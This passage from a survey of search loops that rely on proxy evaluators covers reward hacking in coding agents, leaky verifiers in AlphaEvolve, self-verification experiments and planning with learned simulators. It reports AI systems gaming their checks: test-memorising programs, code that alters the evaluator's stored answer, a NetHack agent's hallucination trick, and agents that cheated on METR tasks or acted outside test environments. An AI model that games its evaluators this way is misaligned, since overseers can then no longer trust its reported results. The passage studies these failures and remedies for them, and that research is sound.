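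Zhao and colleagues tested the coding agents with three search strategies. The first extends a single chain of versions, the second does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score, and the third, AIDE, searches a tree. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three. With Codex, AIDE gave the best hidden-test results and keeping the best-scoring version gave the widest gap. OpenCode showed the reverse, with its widest gap under AIDE. Further search steps did not reliably close the gaps, and the worst cases often became worse.

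Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but that name is too strong. It clearly fits one case, in which an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their answers. But an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. The difference measures how much the visible tests overstate quality, without separating exploitation from ordinary bugs.

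Stronger models had smaller gaps, even though nearly all models had the same visible scores. This is further evidence that, when the evaluator is flawed, the base model's competence affects how far people can trust the winning candidate.

### Passing tests and passing review

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with expert judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev reports that this share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

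Reviewers sometimes reject good work, so the maintainers also reviewed patches by people, without knowing which were which. METR's figure of one half already allows for this. According to a summary on daily.dev, the reasons for rejection included failure to fix the fault, damage to unrelated code and poor code quality, so half is not the share of passing patches that don't work. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, and it doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on their ability.

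Tests can also reject correct work. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, also found tests that rejected correct work.

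A test that randomly rejects some correct programs only makes a search longer. A test that rejects every correct program is much worse, because any program it accepts is wrong. If the search runs long enough, it will return a program that reproduces the test's mistake.

Checkers for mathematical answers have a similar fault. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based programs that compare a model's answer with the correct one. On a varied set of questions, 98% to 100% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. If the rejections were random, the strictest checker would make a search nearly three times as long. If a checker cannot read the form a model usually writes its answer in, such as a fraction instead of a decimal, the search may never end.

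### Case reports

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in an evaluator, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". They describe an evaluator that checks an exact condition only approximately as a leaky verifier. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the evaluator tests its value only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass because it is zero at every whole number, although it is negative everywhere else. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models. Some searches also drifted towards trivial solutions with stable scores until the researchers redesigned the verifier.

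FunSearch had an exact score for cap sets, but a program still had to calculate it. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Alex Novikov describes evolved programs that tried to game their evaluators. Some altered their inputs, and others returned unexpected types of data or triggered special cases in the scoring code. One changed the stored answer that the evaluator used for comparison. Faults in the surrounding software can thus turn an evaluator that is exact in principle into a proxy. Novikov thinks searches that evolve code for the evaluator to run are especially prone to this, probably more so than searches that evolve restricted kinds of object.

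In two other accounts in the collection, the evaluators were themselves language models. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, aimed to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. It used one model to write the puzzles and another to label the skills each required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that described simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. As a result, most of the archive's apparent variety was false.

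Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers can find its weaknesses. A classifier scored the responses, and the search found prompts that led the classifier to mark safe responses as unsafe. These useless prompts then filled the search's archive.

A stronger search may exploit a score that weaker searches did not. In the computer game NetHack, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. They guided the training with a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than expected, but it never left the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then waited until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance, which met the condition that the scoring code checked. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found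 this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore rarer parts of the game.

In 2025, Sakana AI withdrew claims that one of its systems had made programs for graphics processors many times faster. Outside users found that one of the programs was slower than the original, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code.

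Exploits can also distort measurements of the models themselves. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

Developers also reported in 2026 that some agents had acted outside their test environments.

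### What anecdotes cannot show

Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and the same number could have come from a thousand projects or a hundred thousand. Researchers are also more likely to scrutinize a hundredfold speed-up than a 2% gain in score, so a small exploit may go into a results table unnoticed.

Even a complete count of exploits would need a clear denominator, because exploits can be very rare among the candidates and still win almost every large search, as with the simulator bug described earlier. The share of candidates that are exploits measures how often the base model produces them, but users deciding how far to trust the loop's output need the share of winners.

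### Remedies and what they cost

Exact arithmetic, which uses whole numbers and fractions, removes errors from rounding and tolerances. If a checker for circle packing ignores overlaps of up to 0.00001, each of 26 circles could have a radius 0.000005 too large, which adds 0.00013 to the sum of the radii. The best AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve packings in the earlier comparison differ by about 0.00012, so the tolerance could determine which system appears to have won. Exact calculations are slower, however, and the fractions can grow to thousands of digits.

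An exact check may also require a narrower class of candidates. For example, a function made of straight segments is nonnegative everywhere if it is nonnegative at the ends of each segment, so a finite number of checks is enough. This restriction excludes curved functions, although many short segments can approximate a curve.

**Held-out evaluation** uses tests kept out of the search loop. Someone has to write these tests and make them different enough from the visible ones to catch problems those miss. SpecBench averages 59 visible and 93 hidden tests per task. Hidden tests lose value with use. If a developer runs ten finalists on them and keeps the best, the hidden tests have become part of the search. Repeatedly revising the program after each result strengthens this selection, even if the loop never has access to the tests.

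Researchers usually repair a scorer after somebody reads a winning program and finds that it does something odd. The ACES researchers gave the labelling model only the code, without the other model's descriptions. The Rainbow Teaming group replaced the numerical score with a judge that compares responses, which proved harder to exploit. Each repair fixes the flaw that somebody noticed and may leave others. Scores from before the repair aren't comparable with later ones, so researchers may have to run the whole search again.

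Some repairs to an evaluator need information that isn't available for a new problem. For example, AlphaCode's developers used correct human solutions to strengthen their contest tests, but an open problem has no known correct solutions.

Human reviewers can apply requirements missing from the score, but they are slow. METR's 296 patches would take about 100 hours to review at 20 minutes each, and 10,000 candidates would take more than 3,000 hours. Reviewers can therefore check only a few finalists, after the loop has selected them using the proxy score. If they reject all the finalists, the search has to start again with a better score.

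Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion experiment in which human review caught an exploit. Researchers trained a controller to keep hot plasma stable inside a reactor at the Swiss Plasma Center. It succeeded by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose. Using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, but nobody had thought to forbid it because no engineer would have done it. The physicists asked the team not to repeat the experiment, and the team retrained the controller without those coils.

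## Experiments in which a language model checks its own work

Many tasks have no test suite, simulator or proof checker, and people review candidates too slowly to guide a search. The easiest evaluator to use is then the model itself, which writes an answer and grades it in response to a second prompt. This helps only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. The difference between these two abilities is called the **generator-verifier gap**.

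Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well a model can pick out its own correct answers. The model answers a question many times, scores each answer and discards those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 50 of which 30 are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that graded at random would have a gap of zero on average.

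Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from open models with up to 72 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained no accuracy from checking their own answers, even though some of those answers were correct. When the grading method was stable, self-checking recovered a larger share of the missing accuracy in larger models.

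Selecting answers by the model's own scores barely helped on trivia questions, since a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. The largest model in one family answered 41% of the questions correctly, and selection added at most 0.3 percentage points.

A task that is easy for a computer to check can still be hard for a language model to check. A few lines of code can check a finished sudoku grid, but a model with 7 billion parameters solved only 2% of small sudoku puzzles and gained nothing from grading its own answers. A model with 72 billion parameters improved from 9% to 26% by grading its own.

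When Song and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the gap grew with larger graders but shrank with stronger generators, because their mistakes were harder to spot. A grader that works well with one generator may therefore fail with a stronger one.

Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on the answers the models had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Individual answers improved, but a large batch became less likely to contain at least one right answer. The researchers suspect that the models rejected rare right answers and settled on wrong ones. A search loop that depends on rare right answers would do worse with a model trained this way.

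### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early reports claimed that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined these claims in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, asked it to find problems in its answer, and then asked the question again with that criticism in the prompt. They did this both with an answer key, which they used to stop the process as soon as the answer was right, and without one.

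The table shows the share of right answers on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Model and test | One answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
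| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, each rejected answer also leaves one fewer option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions, and when it did change an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than the reverse.

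The size of the harm depended on the model and the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo. After two reviews, the best prompt scored half a percentage point below a single answer on both tests, a difference of one question out of 200. For that model, the experiment shows that review didn't help, but it is weak evidence that review lowered accuracy.

The number of attempts and the wording of the prompt accounted for gains that earlier researchers had credited to self-criticism. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, they produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In a constrained writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, a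 single answer scored 81.8%, and reviewing it reduced the score to 75.1%.

### Self-critique against a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgement with that of an exact evaluator on three kinds of problem:

- in Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24;
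- in graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match;
- in Blocksworld, a planning problem, the solver lists the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the names of objects and actions.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 wrote a solution, judged it in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, an ordinary program checked the solution and returned either just the fact that it was wrong or the first error as well. In the last condition, GPT-4 got no feedback and received the original prompt each time until the program accepted a solution. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved in each domain.

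| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 15 fresh answers, program checks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 fresh answers, program checks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

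GPT-4's verdicts on colourings explain the fall from 16% to 2%. It accepted 5 of 118 right colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Its approval therefore gave no useful information, and the loop usually rejected a right colouring and went on to a worse one. GPT-4 judged Game of 24 solutions much better, accepting 79% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones, but self-critique still didn't help.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this in three of the four domains. The exception is ordinary Blocksworld, where feedback that named the first error raised the solve rate from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 fresh answers. Precise feedback seems to help when the model understands the problem well enough to act on it.

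The fresh answers also fit the theory of repeated sampling. If each attempt had a 16% chance of colouring any given graph correctly, 15 attempts per graph would have coloured about 93% of the graphs, but they coloured only 40%. GPT-4 had almost no chance of colouring some graphs, even with a perfect checker.

### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Based on these results, the same research group proposed that a language model should suggest plans and outside critics should judge them (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*). Hard critics check correctness, for example with a plan validator, unit tests or a simulator. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models. A controller merges the criticisms into the next prompt. The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

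The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics, but the loop finds a plan only if the model can suggest a good one. In trials with a plan validator, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds but only about 10% in the disguised version, where it had difficulty proposing plausible plans. This matches the weaker form of the competence bound, in which checking removes wrong candidates but can't supply missing ones.

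People still have to build the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to help write a model of each domain once, with a language model drafting it, so that nobody has to correct individual plans. They concede that a conventional planning program can be orders of magnitude more efficient where one exists, and they argue for their design on problems that no such program covers. On a travel-planning benchmark, the loop produced acceptable plans in still only about 4% of cases, up from 0.7% for GPT-3.5.

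Their stronger claim, that language models can't verify plans because they retrieve approximate memories, goes beyond what the experiments show. They acknowledge in a footnote that training could teach a model to verify plans, though without a guarantee.

### When judge and generator share a blind spot

A judge with a low average error rate can still fail in a loop if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Shared mistakes are likely when one model both generates and judges. A model that has learned a false version of a theorem will use it in proofs and accept it when grading them.

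Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of a statement, 10 of them correct, and the judge accepts every correct proof and 10% of the incorrect ones. The judge then accepts 10 correct proofs and 99 incorrect ones, so about 9% of the accepted proofs are correct.

At this same error rate, a judge that misses errors at random has an independent 10% chance of accepting a wrong proof on each check. A loop that requires three approvals then accepts only about one wrong proof along with the 10 right ones, so 91% of the accepted proofs are right. A second judge catches the errors in 891 of the wrong proofs but misses those in the same 99 every time. It still accepts those 99 however many times it checks, and the share of right proofs among those accepted stays at 9%.

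Writing more proofs doesn't change this share either, as with any flawed checker. If the model can't prove a statement, every proof of it that the judge accepts is wrong. Revision can add to the problem, because when the model rewrites each rejected proof until the judge accepts it, some rewrites remove the error and others replace it with one that the judge can't detect.

A single measurement of the false-positive rate can't distinguish the two judges, but grading the same proofs repeatedly can, if someone other than the judges knows which proofs are correct.

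### Models trained to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a better judge of proofs. They had mathematicians grade machine-written proofs of contest problems as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with small faults or 0 for fatally flawed, then trained a model to predict the grades and list the faults.

Under this reward, the model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the correct low grade, even if it invented the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. With the meta-verifier, the average quality of the grader's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

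The trained grader then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model. Shao and colleagues found that when this model had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on how accurately the model assessed it. The model could then get some reward for reporting an error in its proof, and more for fixing the error first.

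For the hardest problems, they ran a search loop with no outside checker:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and produces 64 separate assessments of each.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the best average grades.
3. It pairs each with eight of its assessments, preferring those that report faults, and the model writes a revised proof for each pair.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 assessments.

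Human experts then graded the winning proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 assessments, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a trained model can judge contest proofs well enough to guide a search, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 could not judge graph colourings well enough to do so.

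The evidence covers only contest-style problems. Besides the 24 from three contests, Shao and colleagues report results on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, where their own experts graded the proofs. The system beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. Shao and colleagues didn't test the same model with an equal budget and no grader. Their evidence that proofs improved with successive revisions is weaker, because the system's own grader measured the improvement and would have missed any fault that the writer and grader both overlook.

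The 64 assessments have the same limit. If the model detects a flaw only 5% of the time, 64 assessments have about a 96% chance of catching it, but if it never detects the flaw, repeating the assessment doesn't help. Requiring all 64 to pass a proof also requires a low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly objects to a correct proof in 1% of assessments, that proof will pass all 64 only about half the time.

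### Combining weak judges

Using many different models as judges should reduce shared errors. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* with a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, gave 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 open reward models and judges scored the answers.

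Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy without knowing the right answers, using how often the judges agree. Accurate judges tend to agree with one another because each is usually right, while one that answers at random agrees with the others only by chance. Weaver then gives the better judges more weight and drops the worst.

The average scores were:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
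| Majority vote among 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection from the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the gap as the shortfall from perfect selection, which is 4.2 points for Weaver. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a good judge makes the gap larger, and Weaver's would be about 19 points. Figures from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

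The researchers also tested an existing method in which a single model checks its own answers. Choosing from 100 answers, the method scored within 0.6 points of a single answer on each of the four sets. The sceptical 2023 result therefore held for a newer model.

Weaver's estimates assume that once you know whether an answer is right, the judges' verdicts are independent of one another. Judges that make the same mistakes violate this assumption and could look reliable because they agree. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges gave diminishing returns, which they attribute partly to correlated biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a very difficult set of competition problems, where few of the sampled answers were right.

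Weaver relies partly on known answers, using labels for about 1% of the test questions to estimate how often the generator is right. One refinement also groups the questions by their ratio of right to wrong answers, which nobody would know for a new set of problems.

### Self-checking in the systems of 2026

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think, checks its own work on research mathematics. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it writes a solution or proof sketch, then repeatedly verifies and corrects it until the result seems reliable. It can also search the web to confirm that a theorem it cites exists, and use outside tools to check complex expressions. Unlike repeated self-review, these tools supply information that the model may lack.

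*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al., 2026) claims autonomous solutions to four open questions. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a screening of 700 Erdős problems addressed 13, of which five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in the literature. Those eight show that a proof can be correct without being new, which checking the reasoning alone doesn't reveal. These figures count successes, so they don't give the verifier's false-positive rate. Aarhus University notes in an announcement about a related system that human experts must check proofs written in ordinary language.

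None of the controlled experiments in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how many of the sceptical results still apply to them. The finding that self-review makes answers worse is the least likely to apply, because it came from models with little or no training in review, and DeepSeek's work shows that such training can make self-review useful. Models' tendency to approve their own flawed work has lasted longer, since DeepSeek still had to correct it in 2025. The errors in OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts suggest that wrong proofs still get through, but they don't show how often the model's own checks fail, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's verdicts on its rejected attempts.

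A model's approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, however well trained the model is. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that limits the harm from mistaken approval by using two evaluators. One agent writes a proof in ordinary language, and a verification agent returns criticisms until it accepts the proof. A separate agent then translates the accepted proof into the proof assistant Lean and fills in any gaps. If the verification agent overlooks an error, the translation stalls or the translating agent has to find a repair, so the error only wastes computing time, provided that the formal statement is the intended one.

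## Experiments that plan actions with a learned simulator

A search loop for code can throw away a thousand bad programs because a failed test changes nothing outside the computer. But many useful actions have lasting effects. A web agent can't always cancel an order it has submitted, and a robot can't undo dropping a glass. To compare such actions before taking one, a loop has to predict their results. Engineers who understand a system well can write a simulator by hand, as Google's engineers did for its data centres. Otherwise, they can train a model to predict the results of an action. This is a **learned simulator**, usually called a world model.

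### The planning loop

Planning with a learned simulator usually follows these steps:

1. The program observes the current situation, for example through a camera.
2. It proposes several sequences of actions.
3. The simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. The program scores the predictions, for example by how close they come to the goal.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again.

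In model predictive control, the program makes a new plan after each action because the real result always differs a little from the prediction. If a robot arm is supposed to move a cup 10 centimetres but moves it only 8, the next plan starts from the cup's actual position.

The program often improves its proposals over several rounds before it acts. In the cross-entropy method, it draws a few hundred action sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws the next batch close to them and repeats. Every real action therefore has its own search loop, with the learned simulator as a proxy evaluator.

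### Learned simulators in games

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a game-playing program entirely inside a learned simulator of a level of the video game Doom, where the player must survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a small controller that survived longest in the predicted game. The controller reacted to each frame without planning ahead, but the search used the simulator to score candidate controllers.

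In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the simulator's temperature, which makes its predictions more random. The table shows the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
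|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so a controller could get a nearly perfect score in the simulator without learning to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the best published score of 820 in the real game, where random play scored 210. Finding this best setting required testing controllers in the real game, because the worst ones got the highest scores in the simulator.

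MuZero, a DeepMind program, used a learned simulator to plan ahead. Its predecessor AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by searching with the exact rules of each game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in the search with a trained network. The network predicts the points a move earns, the likely final result and the moves worth considering next, which is all the search needs, so it isn't trained to predict the board.

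MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three games. In Go, it played as well as AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, even when both searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as MuZero's searches during training. On 57 Atari video games, it set a new record, but longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model was less accurate on Atari.

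Different training data probably explain much of the contrast with Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator learned only from random play, so the search could lead the controller into situations missing from the simulator's training data. MuZero kept playing the real games and retraining on the results. If its search wrongly favoured a position, the program played into it and trained on the actual result. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended a similar cycle for harder tasks.

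This remedy requires a lot of real experience. MuZero's main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A more data-efficient version used 200 million, or about 39 days. A robot or a web agent can rarely make that many real attempts.

### Language models that predict outcomes

A language model is trained on descriptions of many actions and their consequences, so it may be able to act as a simulator without further training. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) tested this with a method called RAP, in which one model both proposes steps and predicts their results. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem described earlier, a program lists the legal moves and the language model predicts how each would change the stacks. Each move's score combines the probability the model assigns to it with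 the number of goal conditions the predicted stacks meet. A tree search extends the most promising sequences of moves and sometimes returns to less explored ones.

The table shows the share of problems solved, by the minimum number of moves they require.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, ten plans, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
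| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With simulated search, the small model did better than a much stronger model that answered once. It also did far better than drawing ten plain samples and having a perfect judge pick the best, although 20 rounds of tree search take many more model calls than ten samples.

This success depended partly on people, who wrote the rules for legal moves and the score for partial progress. An ordinary program could also have simulated the blocks without errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model chose its own sub-questions and "simulated" each step by answering them. RAP solved 48.6%, slightly more than the 46.8% solved by a majority vote among ten answers.

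Success also fell as plans grew longer. With the larger Llama 2 70B and ten rounds of search, RAP solved 74% of six-move problems, 48% of eight-move problems and 9% of twelve-move problems when the examples in its prompt gave no hint about plan length.

Websites are a better test, since nobody can write exact rules for all of them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, an agent that proposes several actions on a web page and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a model describes in a sentence or two what the page would show afterwards. GPT-4o then rates the predicted result as complete, on track or incorrect, and the agent carries out the action with the best average rating.

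The researchers compared WebDreamer with an agent that doesn't look ahead and with one that searches by trying actions and going back. The second agent works only on websites that the researchers can reset, so they could run it only on VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on privately hosted sites. The other two sets have about 100 tasks each on live websites.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
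|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Search with real actions | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

On the live websites, the agent completed eleven more tasks on one set and five more on the other when it used GPT-4o's predictions. Either gain could be partly luck, but the agent improved on all three sets. It was also four to five times as fast as the search with real actions.

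In an ablation by Gu and colleagues, the agent improved only a little when GPT-4o rated the proposed actions without predicting their results, which shows that the predictions themselves contributed. The choice of simulator also mattered. The small model Qwen2-VL-7B gave no benefit on two of the three sets, while Dreamer-7B, the same model after training on 3.1 million recorded web actions, came close to GPT-4o. WebDreamer has no outside test of the actions, so a model's limits affect both the proposed actions and their evaluation.

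WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one action ahead. To look two or three actions ahead, the model has to propose further actions on pages that exist only as descriptions, and it often proposed helpful-looking actions that such pages wouldn't offer. Every route then looked promising, so the ratings no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

### Planning for a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the planning loop to a physical robot. It first trains a network on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet, to represent what a scene contains. It then trains a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the current scene and an arm movement, the predictor predicts how the network's representation will change, without generating an image of the future scene.

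The user provides a photograph of the goal. The program simulates 800 movements in each of ten rounds of the cross-entropy method and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the photograph. This takes 16 seconds per action. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, the same computer took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, and the robot failed all 20 attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

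The developers tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In 20 attempts per object, the robot arm picked up and placed a cup 16 times and a box 13 times. Octo, a model that learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded three times with the cup and twice with the box.

People did much of the long-range planning, however. For these tasks they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions to find one that worked, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the predictor's training data contained few larger ones. According to *V-JEPA 2*, longer plans are hard because errors accumulate from one prediction to the next and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

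### When more planning gives worse plans

A harder search can also favour actions that the simulator wrongly scores highly, as with any proxy evaluator. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. All their tasks ran in ordinary simulated environments, which served as the ground truth.

In one task, an object has to pass through a door into another room. The planner used the cross-entropy method with a learned simulator called DINO-WM, drawing 300 action sequences per round. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the plans failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

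Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of simulator, task and planning method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while the other six lost 8% or less. A developer therefore can't know without testing whether a planner will have large losses.

Limiting actions to the range in the training data, much as the V-JEPA 2 team did, helped only partly. It reduced the loss from 52% to 37% on the door task. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the loss stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the simulator predicted wrongly. Failed plans were also hard to detect from the simulator's output, since their predicted futures looked about as normal as those of successful plans.

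To repair the planner, Tian and colleagues added a second network that estimates the movement between two successive predicted states. A plan loses points if it calls for a different movement. On the door task, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The network works like a second evaluator with partly different mistakes, but it checks plans only against predicted states, so a plan can pass when the prediction is wrong. Part of the original fault came from the training data, in which some recorded positions didn't match the images. A simulator retrained on corrected positions reached 82%.

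Replanning after each real observation also solves only part of the problem. With replanning, the planner succeeded on the cube task 70% of the time without the check and 81% with it.

A theoretical result suggests that no learned simulator can rule this out entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it rates one way of behaving above another that is better in the real world. The paper's theorem applies when the set of possible behaviours is large enough, for instance when it includes every strategy that can change over time. Any simulator that ranks those strategies differently from reality, without rating them all equal, must then reverse at least one pair, rather than only missing some differences. The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs a simulator reverses or whether a search will find them. Under a looser definition of exploitability,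 the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to be safe.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Robotics researchers also use learned simulators to compare finished controllers, called policies, because testing one on real robots takes many hours of staff time. In a video simulator, the controller chooses an action based on a generated image, the simulator generates the next image, and a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded.

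*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that the simulator should preserve the controllers' ranking, success rates and risks. Researchers commonly report two measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 when real and simulated success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. To calculate rank violation, researchers find the largest gap in real success rate between each controller and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these gaps. If a simulator reverses the order of two controllers with real success rates of 40% and 60%, the rank violation for that pair is 0.2.

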